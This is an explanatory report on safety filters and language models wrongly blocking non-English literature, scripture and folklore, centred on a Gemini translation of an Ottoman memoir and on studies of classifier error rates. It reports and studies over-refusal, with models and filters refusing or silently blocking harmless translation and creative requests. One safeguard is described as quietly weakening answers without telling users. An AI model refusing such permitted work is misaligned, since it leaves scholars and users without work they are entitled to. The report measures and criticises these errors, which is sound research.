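# Safety filter false positives on non-English literature, scripture and folklore

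## Safety filters, false positives and heritage texts

Osman Agha, an Ottoman prisoner of war in Austria, tells in his memoir of 1724 how his captor sent him to a blacksmith's workshop for a pair of shackles. His word for the workshop, *kerhâne*, means "brothel" in modern Turkish. When Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, used Google's Gemini model to translate the memoir, a safety filter blocked this sentence, partly for being sexually explicit. Tekgürler believes the word's modern meaning caused the mistake.

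A false positive is a harmless text or request that a filter treats as harmful. Companies that offer language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, use filters to block hate speech, threats, sexual material and dangerous instructions. These filters also process heritage texts, which are literary, religious, historical or traditional works, written or oral, that a community passes on, such as scripture, epics, folk tales, songs and old memoirs. Many contain killing, seduction, curses and abuse of rival faiths.

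A false positive does more harm in a low-resource language, one with little digital text or labelled data for training models, because a user with no other tool has no easy way around the filter. Tekgürler knows of no translation system built for Ottoman Turkish, and reports anecdotally that scholars of the period already use general language models instead.

### Where a filter can stop a text

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, mostly from the web, and use pre-training filters to remove some documents before training starts. The simplest filter is a word list, which flags any document that contains a listed term. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) recounts that the makers of C4, a large English web collection, dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words that a search engine had first used to clean up its autocomplete suggestions. Word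 lists miss hateful pages that avoid the listed words and discard harmless pages that use them in academic, rhetorical or expository writing, according to *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021).

Newer pre-training filters score whole documents. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model of the same name, whose developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. This quota removes the same share however toxic a language's web pages are. The developers of a Hindi collection set a fixed score threshold instead. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports that 498,892 of about 83.6 million documents, or 0.6%, exceeded it, and that the developers kept these documents in a separate subset for later study. Users of a model get no notice if a filter removed a ballad from its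 training data.

Once a model is in service, a separate model called a moderation classifier may check the user's request, the model's answer or both, scoring the text for categories of harm such as hate speech or sexual content. Google describes its filters as a layer independent of the language model and acknowledges that they may occasionally block benign content. When content is blocked, programs that call Gemini through Google's developer interface receive an error with a code such as "safety", while the company's testing site shows a "Content blocked" notice, according to Google's *Safety settings*. On the company's cloud service, a blocked answer comes back with an empty text field and a code for the reason, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

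Other blocks are easier to overlook. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that a classifier block on its Claude models arrives as a successful response marked "refusal", so software that checks only for errors will miss it. A long translation can lose a few sentences this way without anyone noticing. Tekgürler likewise notes that mistakes in a translation stand out, but code that moves on to the next sentence after an error can hide a gap.

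When a request triggers a classifier in Anthropic's own apps, the user sees either a notice that a less capable model has taken over or an outright block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced AI and attempts to copy the model's reasoning. None of them targets literature, but creative work can trigger them. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools on the design of interactive stories, found that Claude Fable 5 rejected four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content". Fortune (2026) reported that one safeguard weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about AI development without notifying users. Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible after an outcry, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

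Default filter settings also change between model versions. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, Google leaves the adjustable filters off unless a developer turns them on, but built-in protections against harms such as child endangerment always apply. The Ottoman memoir case involved an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A language model can also refuse a request itself, in an ordinary written reply. Over-refusal is a model's refusal of harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. It is hard to study because few harmless prompts reliably provoke it. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) therefore generated 80,000 candidate prompts automatically and added 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

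Researchers do not always distinguish model refusals from classifier blocks. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counted a request as a refusal if a filter on Microsoft's Azure service stopped it before the model produced any output. That choice makes sense in a study of what users receive, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know which component to repair.

Platform moderation comes last, when someone publishes the text. Social networks and video sites scan posts with software, remove some automatically and send others to human reviewers. The person who posted may receive a removal notice, a warning label or an account penalty, or may notice only that fewer people see the post. Reviewers have limited time, which affects how the software is designed. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes this constraint for teams that review logged conversations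 with AI assistants. Every false positive takes reviewer time, so a team may fix the share of safe items it will allow to be flagged, then measure how much harmful content the classifier detects within that limit. A human reviewer can correct a classifier's mistake only if they can read the language and recognise the work.

### How to count the errors

Most classifiers produce a score, and the filter acts when the score passes a threshold, so a lower threshold blocks more. Google's developer interface, for example, sorts content into four levels of probability, from negligible to high, and lets a developer block only the highest level or everything from "low" upward. The levels measure how likely the content is to be unsafe, not how severe it would be. Google notes that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would find the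 second sentence more severe.

When a filter flags a text that does break the rules, the result is a true positive. A harmful text that it lets through is a false negative, and a harmless text that it lets through is a true negative. Three measures follow:

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful: true positives divided by true positives plus false positives.
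- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter wrongly flags: false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives.

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 folk texts, 100 of which break the rules, and runs the same filter on them at two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Harmful texts flagged | 90 | 70 |
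| Harmful texts missed | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 41% |

At the lower threshold, the filter flags only 5% of harmless texts, but about 85% of its flags are wrong because harmful texts are so rare. It wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless texts and correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones. In a collection where half the texts broke the rules, the same filter would reach a precision of about 95%. A filter can therefore do very well on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts and still produce mostly false alarms in an archive where harmful texts are rare. Raising the threshold spares 396 harmless texts but lets 20 more harmful ones through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the harmful texts could do.

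Polish data show similar proportions. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, ran several classifiers on 3,000 random prompts that people had sent to Polish-language models, and human annotators checked the flagged ones. Llama Guard 3 8B, a multilingual classifier from Meta, had a precision of 13.62%, or about 44 correct flags out of 323, with the other 279 wrong. Wróbel and colleagues report its false positive rate as 9.30%, which is 279 divided by all 3,000 prompts. The usual definition divides by the harmless prompts alone, which gives at least 9.4%. These were everyday prompts, so the figures don't measure the rate on Polish folk tales.

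The same team moved a threshold in its own classifier, whose first version was too sensitive to talk of crime. The team recalibrated only that category and did not change how it trained the model. In the smaller version of the classifier, wrong flags on the 3,000 prompts fell from 36 to 19, but recall on a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70% to 56%.

No single measure is enough to judge a filter. A classifier that flags nothing has a perfect false positive rate, so *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, highlights the best false positive rates only among models that catch at least half of the unsafe content. Summary scores can also mislead. On requests, Iris Content Guard scored 88.8% on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.5%. But when Ovalle and colleagues let each flag at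 most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold.

Some developers accept false positives on purpose. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) chose recall over precision in its list of excluded sites, and states that the list contains many harmless ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, which cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The argument for blocking so broadly depends on the size of the possible harm, so it is much weaker for a filter that screens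 ballads for insults.

### Why heritage texts are hard to label

To calculate recall, precision or the false positive rate, someone must first sort the texts into harmful and harmless. This is difficult for heritage texts. When a filter flags violence in an epic, sex in love poetry or sectarian contempt in religious polemic, that content is usually present, and whether the text is harmless depends on the task, the audience and the rule.

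A historian might ask for a translation of an old poem that curses a rival sect, a librarian for a catalogue entry and a teacher for class notes. Another user might ask for new verses in the same style about a community that lives nearby today. All four requests contain the same hostile words, but only the request for imitation produces new abuse. The use-mention distinction separates saying something with harmful words from quoting, translating or discussing them. Tekgürler considers it debatable whether translation is strictly a case of mention, but argues that the two are alike, and gives the example of a court interpreter, who must accurately render testimony about an assault however ugly the language.

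The same request can call for different filtering depending on the audience. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares general safety categories with ones written for children. MinorBench, a safety test for young users, counts even suggestive material as sexual content. That standard would flag much classical love poetry that a university seminar could read without difficulty.

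Safety rules also differ between institutions. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reproduces one set of rules for an Arab book publisher and another for a language-learning service. The publisher's rules allow general historical mentions of war and of heroism in battle, without violent detail. The language-learning rules forbid violence even in hypothetical scenarios. A brief summary of a heroic epic would therefore be acceptable under the publisher's rules but not the language-learning service's, while a full translation that describes wounds would break both.

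People who build safety tests disagree about ordinary material too. Ovalle and colleagues used two language models to compare the labels in public benchmarks with their own policy, and both models classified about 16% of the labels as conflicting with it. Wróbel and colleagues included disagreement in their training data. More than 1,500 volunteers rated their Polish texts, with seven or eight raters per text, and the team trained its classifier to predict the percentage of raters who saw harm. For the evaluation, however, the team counted a text as harmful in a category only when at least 60% of raters said so, so flagging a text that 55% considered harmful counts as a false positive.

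Folk tales also raise the question of whether to label the tale or a particular retelling. *Talking to Extraordinary Objects* (2026) notes that they begin as oral stories, cross languages and exist beyond any single retelling. One collector may have written down a bawdy version and another a mild one. A filter processes only the version it is given, so a block on one retelling is weak evidence about the tale as a whole.

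### Three kinds of disputed flag

A contested flag may mean that the filter misinterpreted the text, failed to account for its purpose, or applied a rule that is itself disputed. Providers typically return a category and perhaps a score, but no reason, so outsiders often have to infer the cause.

In a misreading, the filter gets the words wrong. The Ottoman workshop appears to be an example. Once someone who knows the language explains the word, no objection to the text remains, and the flag is a false positive under any sensible rule.

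Sometimes the filter identifies the words correctly but ignores why they are there. Elsewhere in the Ottoman memoir, a speaker accuses another man of violating a young woman who now fears that she is pregnant. Gemini's filter rated the sentence as sexually explicit content of high severity, although the speaker is condemning an assault. Word lists are especially prone to this error. *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) reports that a keyword scan of 5,000 machine-written English fables flagged about one in eight, usually for a mild word such as "steal", "fight" or "lie". Manual inspection found that the words served the moral, since the thieves and liars suffered for their actions. These fables are not heritage texts, but traditional fables use the same device. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier covering 46 languages, argues that a filter must learn to detect unsafe intent instead of unsafe-looking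 words.

When a filter blocks a text without considering its purpose, the block is a false positive only if the rule allows for that purpose, as many rules do. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* bar depictions of sexual assault but take educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses into account.

With a disputed rule, the filter reads the text correctly and applies the policy as written, but critics object to the policy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can change. According to the blogger thezvi's summary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version lets a model transform user-supplied text containing certain restricted material, such as sensitive personal data, but not sexual content involving minors. The ban would cover an old romance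 with a love scene involving a fifteen-year-old heroine, even if a scholar wanted only a translation. Defenders of the ban can reply that an exemption for old books would be easy to abuse.

Published rules at least let people see the disagreement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Blocking the romance would be a true positive under the company's rule but a false positive under the scholar's, so an error rate that mixes such cases with ones where the filter misread the text has no clear meaning.

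## Why filters misread old, sacred and traditional texts

In many places, wedding guests sing songs that tease the groom. This couplet is an invented illustration:

> Fat is our bride, and you, fool at the gate,
> will die of your longing if she makes you wait.

A word list might flag a verse for containing "fool", a classifier might score it like an online insult, and a language model might refuse to translate it. Researchers have measured several of the weaknesses behind such errors, but nearly always on modern comments and chatbot requests. The error rates they found therefore do not apply directly to heritage texts, even where the same weakness probably matters.

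### Word lists and lookalike words

*MuTox* (2024) compared an English word list with human judgements of recorded speech. Variants of "stupid" and "fool" produced many flags but were among the least precise entries, while flags for the most common obscenities were correct more than 80% of the time. Fools are stock characters in folk tales and proverbs, so mild insults probably cause more false positives in these texts than obscenities do.

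Lists in other languages vary widely in quality. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), from a project to translate 200 languages, describes a list for each language. The median list has 143 entries. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, tested these lists on machine translations of two sets of English sentences. One set held 472,991 short statements about people, such as "I am a disabled parent", and the other was a smaller standard set of formal sentences. Human reviewers then checked the flagged translations.

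| Language | Wrong flags, statements about people | Wrong flags, formal sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (Simplified) | 29 of 49 (59%) | 1 of 2 |
| Western Persian | 427 of 1,192 (36%) | 9 of 9 |
| Kinyarwanda | 313 of 5,264 (6%) | 19 of 23 |
| Basque | 45 of 4,802 (1%) | 2 of 2 |
| French | 1 of 898 | no flags |
| Spanish | 0 of 1,827 | no flags |
| Catalan | 0 of 158 | 1 of 1 |

Costa-jussà and colleagues call these false positive rates, but they measure the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless sentences that were flagged. On the formal sentences, 32 of 37 flags were wrong, because toxic text was even rarer there than in the imagined folk archive. The results leave out 27 languages, including Sanskrit, Tamil and Hindi, because the team's method could not reliably separate their words. The team also dropped Igbo and Pangasinan because too many entries on those languages'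 lists were toxic only in some contexts.

The evidence on lookalike words is more limited. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, lists harmless homonyms of slurs as a category of false positives. Dialects cause similar problems. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 specialists who work on harmful content or language tools in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Participants said technology companies' keyword lists ignore dialect differences. One cited *mathikkalla*, which means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" elsewhere.

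The evidence that filters misread words whose meaning has changed over the centuries consists of single cases such as the Ottoman "workshop", and Google does not say whether a word list contributed to that block. The 200 lists were compiled under instructions to avoid archaic word forms, which should prevent some flags on old insults but does not protect an innocent old word that is spelled like a modern obscenity.

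### Classifiers and unfamiliar language

Recent classifiers often take context into account. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an English-language safety test built around alarming words. A word list containing "bomb" would flag one of these prompts, which asks how not to "bomb" a test at school.

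A classifier trained on labelled examples may learn a shortcut. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) examined a public set of comments in Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English in Latin letters. The misogynistic comments used words about women, while the harmless ones were mostly office talk and casual chat. Simple classifiers separated the two almost perfectly when the training and test comments were chosen at random. When the test comments followed sentence patterns absent from training, average scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.93 out of 1, which showed that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise a topic.

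Training examples also tend to be recent. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) tested seven ready-made classifiers, at least three of which were trained partly on labelled comments from news sites. The training data for such a classifier probably included many angry comments containing "you", "fool" and "die", and few wedding songs, so it could give the couplet a high score. Unfamiliar text could also score too low, so unfamiliarity alone does not predict a false positive.

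*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), the study closest to the case of old texts, ran existing classifiers on material intended for training language models and found that many of the highest-scoring texts were not toxic by its own standards. It suggests that archaic language may have caused one score of 0.99, because the classifier had not learned from such language. This is a reasonable guess, but some of the literary texts also described violence, which could raise a score in any style. A researcher could separate the two explanations by modernising a passage's wording, leaving its events unchanged and comparing the scores.

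The same researchers found high scores on Spanish, Portuguese and French texts with many capital letters and characters garbled by scanning. Scanning errors are common in digitised historical texts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, estimates that scanning corrupted 1.57% of the words in its books. It cites earlier studies in which language software performed worse as scan quality fell. Those studies did not test safety filters, so the effect on false positives is an inference.

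Even when a text is clean, processing loses information in some languages. Language models split words into pieces before processing them, usually according to how often letter sequences occur. Specialists told Shahid and colleagues that this works badly for Quechua and Tamil, which build long words from many meaningful parts. Their examples are mostly of abuse that filters miss. For instance, software may reduce a Tamil word for "nipples" to a root meaning "sprout". The same kind of error could presumably make a filter read a harmless word as offensive.

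Old texts are more familiar to models in some languages than in others. Quechua researchers complained to Shahid and colleagues that companies make up for scarce data with Bible translations and the diaries of colonial-era priests. A model trained on these texts may handle scripture better than current slang, but it would still lack Quechua examples labelled as harmful or harmless.

### Quoting and translating harmful words

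Much heritage work mentions harmful words without using them. The best-known test of whether language models can tell the difference is *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). It paired each hateful or false statement with counterspeech, a reply that opposed the statement and often repeated its words. One reply traced the charge that Jews are greedy to medieval stereotypes.

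The researchers first asked models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4, the most accurate model they tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. They then asked whether each text was itself hateful or misinforming. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. Perspective, a widely used Google classifier, wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate based on its toxicity score.

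The two kinds of error were linked. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use, but only 4.5% of the others. Difficult replies could have caused both errors, but changing the prompt provided stronger evidence that the first led to the second. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the share of replies to hate that GPT-4 wrongly flagged from 8.9% to 5.4%. Adding examples and a request to reason step by step lowered this to 1.6%. The share of real hate that GPT-4 caught fell only slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%.

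Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues suspected that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. The same pattern would be a problem for scholarly editions, but the researchers studied only counterspeech and explicitly left translation for future work.

The models in that experiment are now old, and later results are mixed:

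- Yadav and Bhardwaj wrote Hinglish sentence pairs in which one sentence calls a woman a slur and the other says that doing so is wrong. A leading language model labelled every pair correctly. The best simple classifier got 82% of the pairs fully right, and its errors were missed abuse, not wrongly flagged counterspeech.
- Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested the best available classifier for each of eight languages on tweets from a single day in 2022. They inspected harmless tweets among the 0.5% with the highest hate scores. Rude language that attacked no protected group was the largest source of error, and tweets that quoted or mentioned hate were another. GPT-5.1 also caught most hate only at the cost of many wrong flags, though the team did not break down its errors in this way.
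- *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of models blocking requests that merely mention harmful procedures. Its authors conclude that models sometimes follow broad safety habits instead of the rule they have been given.

The perfect score on the Hinglish pairs probably overstates how well a model would do on heritage texts. In those pairs, an explicit phrase such as "is wrong" marks the mention. A villain's curse in an epic usually comes with no such comment, and the user's request may be the only sign that the curse is being mentioned. If a folklorist asked for a translation of the wedding couplet, a careful model would treat the insult as the singers' words. A model that missed the distinction might mistake the request for an attempt to mock someone's weight and refuse.

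### Topics that raise suspicion

Filters can flag harmless text even when it contains no offensive words. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave eleven language models English comments that human raters had judged harmless. All the models flagged comments with offensive words at a higher rate than those without. But comments without such words were far more common, and they made up roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged "Yes you are." to be toxic.

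Wang and colleagues suspected that models fill in a missing context and then react to it. When they asked the models to explain their decisions, they got only vague, formulaic answers, so they used an indirect method with three models. They collected short comments that a model had wrongly flagged despite the absence of offensive words, and asked the same model who was most likely to have written each comment and in what situation. They then measured how similar the comment and the imagined situation were to 25 topics, using numerical representations of meaning. For each topic, they calculated

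*gap = similarity(topic, imagined situation) − similarity(topic, comment).*

A positive gap means that the model added the topic. The score for a topic is the share of positive gaps minus the share of negative ones. Finally, the researchers repeated the procedure on comments that the model had correctly passed and subtracted that score. The difference shows how much more strongly the topic is associated with false positives than with correctly passed comments. It was largest for debate, conspiracy and politics, and small for race. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer errors than the other two models, but its errors had a stronger political pattern.

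Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a filter may flag a text for reasons other than an imagined situation. They therefore ran a more direct test on 5,000 harmless comments, adding a short introduction that placed each one in a discussion about politics, the workplace, Democrats, Republicans or a neutral subject. Compared with the neutral introduction, "politics" raised the false positive rate by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the model, and "republicans" by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Topic therefore affects the decision, but the effect in this test was small.

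None of the introductions mentioned religion, war or marriage, which matter more for heritage texts. In the 2024 counterspeech experiment, however, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of the replies that defended Jews and 0.8% of those that defended migrants. The replies may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that filters are more likely to flag a text about an often-attacked group, whatever the text says about that group. Sectarian poems and religious disputations would be obvious candidates for such false positives.

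### When language models supply the labels

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to label text, and the models' biases can then enter the data that others use to train or test filters. Yue compared language models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments and found that the models strongly tended to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity.

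Among comments that most human raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed the same pattern. So did five open models, even when Yue set them to flag only as many comments as the human raters had.

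Yue also edited the comments to check whether the pronoun itself mattered. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among harmless comments with three second-person words, as many as in the wedding couplet, changing those words to the third person lowered Haiku's flag rate by 13 percentage points. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments raised the flag rate. Showing the model the comment that each one replied to did not solve the problem.

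This is unusually good evidence of a cause, because the edits changed little besides the pronouns. Its relevance to heritage texts is less certain. Prayers, laments and love songs often address a listener, but Yue did not test verse, other languages or older forms such as "thou". The bias also depends on the setting. Haiku showed it on text from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not on chatbot conversations.

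Developers could easily overlook such a bias, because a labeller can agree fairly well with people overall even if its mistakes are concentrated in one kind of text. A filter trained on its labels might then learn to treat direct address as suspect, although Yue's experiment did not test this.

### Are the norms American?

Critics often say that filters apply American standards of harm. The word "fat" in the couplet is an example. A Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that Americans see the word as body shaming, while in Africa fat is considered beautiful and opulent. The specialist said that Perspective got such cases wrong by applying an "American scale". An American standard would also miss some insults, such as "dawg", which the specialist said is friendly in America but disrespectful in Kenya.

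Another participant, who worked in the industry, described how models learn from Western news reports to associate "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great") with terrorism, although people use the phrase to express everyday joy and sorrow. A model whose training data contains the phrase mainly in reports of attacks may misread a prayer even if everyone agrees on what should count as harmful.

These specialists know the tools and languages well, and their examples make it credible that some judgements follow American usage. But interviews cannot show how often this happens, or whether it explains most false positives on heritage texts.

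High error rates outside English are weaker evidence of American bias than they may appear. Tonneau and colleagues found that Perspective ranked hateful tweets much less accurately in Turkish, Arabic and Indonesian than in French or Spanish. Either American norms or a shortage of training data could produce that pattern. Perspective also did worse in English than in French, Spanish or Portuguese, which a simple bias towards American speech would not explain. The comparison is rough because the measure also depends on how common hate is in each language.

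The word lists also contain ambiguous entries, which are a more direct explanation for the wrong flags than foreign norms. The reviewers counted a flag as wrong when a listed word appeared in a harmless sense. Translators produced most of the lists from an English one, and Costa-jussà and colleagues warn that they may contain "English-centric elements". But foreign norms, if they were the main problem, would not easily explain why 36% of the flags were wrong in Persian, 6% in Kinyarwanda and 1% in Basque.

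In Wang and colleagues' results, mentioning Republicans raised false positives more than mentioning Democrats, which suggests that the models learned associations from American politics. The results do not show what standard the models would apply to a Swahili wedding song.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) tested the same sentences on three classifiers from organisations on three continents. The classifiers were similar in size, so size alone could not explain their disagreements. It says the differences could plausibly reflect the developers' definitions of harm. But the classifiers also learned from different data, which could produce the same disagreements. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, has a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context or policy.

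A filter can also block text that its written rules allow. The example rules in *HaloGuard 1.0* classify as harmless both fictional historical battle scenes and the translation or analysis of sensitive terms. If a filter with such rules blocked an epic, the error would be in how it applied them, regardless of where its developers lived.

Stronger evidence would come from texts on which American and local raters disagree. Suppose raters in Kenya accepted the couplet and raters in the United States objected to "fat". If a filter correctly interpreted the word as praise in this song but still flagged the couplet, American norms would be a good explanation. If a better translation removed the flag, the problem would have been language.

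## Translation experiments: an Ottoman memoir and other tests

A translation request is a simple way to test a filter on a heritage text. The user supplies the text, asks for no new content, and can often compare the output with a published translation to see what the filter withheld. Book-length tests of this kind are rare, but Tekgürler ran one on Osman Agha's memoir.

### The experiment

Osman Agha spent 11 years as a prisoner in Austria in the late seventeenth century. His memoir describes warfare, captivity, a relationship with an Austrian noblewoman and an escape in disguise. The only surviving manuscript is in the British Library. Scholars published a German translation in 1954, a Latin-script transcription of the Ottoman text in 2020 and an English translation in 2021.

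Tekgürler scanned all three and used software to match the Ottoman and German sentences to their English counterparts. This produced 755 Ottoman passages and 1,699 German ones. The Ottoman passages are longer on average because the Ottoman text has about half as many sentences as the German translation (1,095 against 2,101).

Tekgürler adapted sample code from Google, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate each passage into English, and saved the output and the filter's scores. Language models sometimes skip a sentence for no clear reason, so Tekgürler sent every passage that came back untranslated again.

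| | From Ottoman Turkish | From German |
|---|---|---|
| Passages sent | 755 | 1,699 |
| Untranslated after the first pass | 208 (28%) | 363 (21%) |
| Blocked after the second pass | 174 (23%) | 327 (19%) |

The German total leaves out one passage that failed twice without any safety flag. The retry recovered 34 Ottoman passages, about one in six of those that had failed. Tekgürler does not say whether the filter's scores changed between passes or the model had skipped those passages the first time. The paper's abstract gives the blocked share as 14% to 23%, but the counts in the body support only 19% and 23%.

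Neither figure is strictly a false positive rate, because nobody first sorted the passages into harmful and harmless. Tekgürler argues that the memoir doesn't call for violence or hatred and contains no pornography, although it mentions sexual assault, narrates affairs and uses old terms such as "infidel". If nearly all the passages are harmless, as this description suggests, the false positive rate is close to the share of passages blocked.

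### Two scores and four categories

Gemini's adjustable filters covered harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For each category, the filter gave a passage a probability score and a severity score, both between 0 and 1. The probability score is the filter's confidence that the text belongs in the category, and the severity score estimates how harmful the text would be. Google sorts both scores into the same four levels, from negligible to high.

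Google used both scores by default from Gemini 1.5 onwards, and probability alone for older models. Under the two-score method, a filter set to "medium and above" blocks a text if either score reaches medium in any category. An older Google page lists medium as the default threshold, and Tekgürler's results are consistent with it. For instance, the filter blocked one passage after giving sexual content a probability of 0.77 (medium) and a severity of 0.82 (high). The same passage's hate speech severity of 0.38 (low) did not trigger a block.

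This rule could be especially problematic for historical writing. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, gives historical discussions that mention violence as an example of text with low probability but high severity. Under the two-score method, the severity score alone would block such a text. In the memoir, however, the two scores rose together, with a correlation among the flagged passages of 0.914 for Ottoman and 0.935 for German (1 would be a perfect correlation). The filter seldom gave a passage a high severity score and a low probability score.

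Tekgürler lists the blocked passages by the combination of categories they triggered. Adding up the combinations that include each category gives the following totals. The percentages are shares of all blocked passages in that language, and they add up to more than 100% because one passage could trigger several categories.

| Category | From Ottoman Turkish | From German |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 130 (75%) | 184 (56%) |
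| Hate speech | 58 (33%) | 74 (23%) |
| Sexually explicit | 50 (29%) | 138 (42%) |
| Dangerous content | 41 (24%) | 79 (24%) |

Harassment was the most common category in both languages. Google defines it as threatening, intimidating, bullying or abusive comments that target another individual. The memoir describes people threatening and beating one another, but they died about three centuries ago, so translating it cannot harass them.

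The flags also varied with the plot. In the Ottoman text, combined flags for hate speech, dangerous content and harassment were more common near the beginning, when Osman Agha is captured, and near the end, during the escape. Flags for sexual content clustered around the relationship with the noblewoman.

### Three disputed sentences

The sentence about the blacksmith's workshop was the only one that the filter blocked in all four categories. In it, a captor beats Osman Agha, then sends him to be shackled and jailed. The sentence contains nothing sexual, yet it received a severity score of 0.637 for sexual content. When Tekgürler turned the adjustable filters off, Gemini correctly translated *kerhâne* as "forge". The sexual flag was a misreading, apparently because the filter could not work out the word's old meaning from context as the language model did.

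Tekgürler's explanation that the word's modern meaning caused the flag is plausible but unproven. Google's cloud documentation defines both scores as ratings of the model's response, which would have been in English, where "forge" has no sexual meaning. But according to Google's guide for app developers, the filters also check prompts, so the Ottoman word could have caused the flag. A researcher could test this by replacing the Ottoman word with another word for a workshop and sending the sentence again.

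The filter would have blocked the sentence even if it had interpreted *kerhâne* correctly, because it also blocked it for harassment, hate speech and dangerous content. The beating and the shackles probably contributed to those flags. Both are in the text, so the filter's error here was failing to account for the fact that a prisoner is describing his own mistreatment.

The filter flagged the accusation of rape as harassment, dangerous content and sexual content, with a severity score of 0.867 for sexual content. Tekgürler objects that sexual assault is not sexually explicit content, but Google's definition includes any text with "references to sexual acts". The filter arguably followed this written rule, so the dispute is partly about the rule itself. The high severity score is harder to defend, since a filter that considered the speaker's purpose would surely rate a condemnation of assault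 as less severe than pornography.

The filter also blocked an eyewitness account of soldiers killing Muslims. Austrian officers tried to stop their troops from robbing and murdering them, and even shot a few of their own men, but the killing continued. Severity was low for both harassment (0.282) and hate speech (0.357), but the filter blocked the sentence because the probability scores were above 0.6. The sentence would have passed if the rule had required both probability and severity to reach medium.

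The filter seems to have blocked this passage because it mistook a report of violence against Muslims for an attack on them, even though the narrator sympathises with the victims. No ambiguous word explains the block. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it flagged replies that defended Jews. Google defines hate speech as negative or harmful comments that target identity. An eyewitness report does not fit that definition, so the block is a false positive by Google's own standard.

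Tekgürler chose these examples for close reading, and they may not be typical. Nobody has classified all 174 blocked Ottoman passages by cause, but misread sexual words are unlikely to be the main one, because 124 of the passages had no flag for sexual content.

### A limit that no setting removes

The filter blocked one passage, which contained sexual content about a minor, at every setting. It appears to have classified the passage correctly, so any dispute is about the rule against such content.

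A fixed limit is defensible in this case. A filter cannot verify from a single passage that the text comes from an old manuscript, and anyone could make that claim about new material. A translation would also create a new sexual text about a child, whatever the age of the original. The loss to scholarship is small by comparison, since a historian who needs the passage can use a published translation or work with a human translator.

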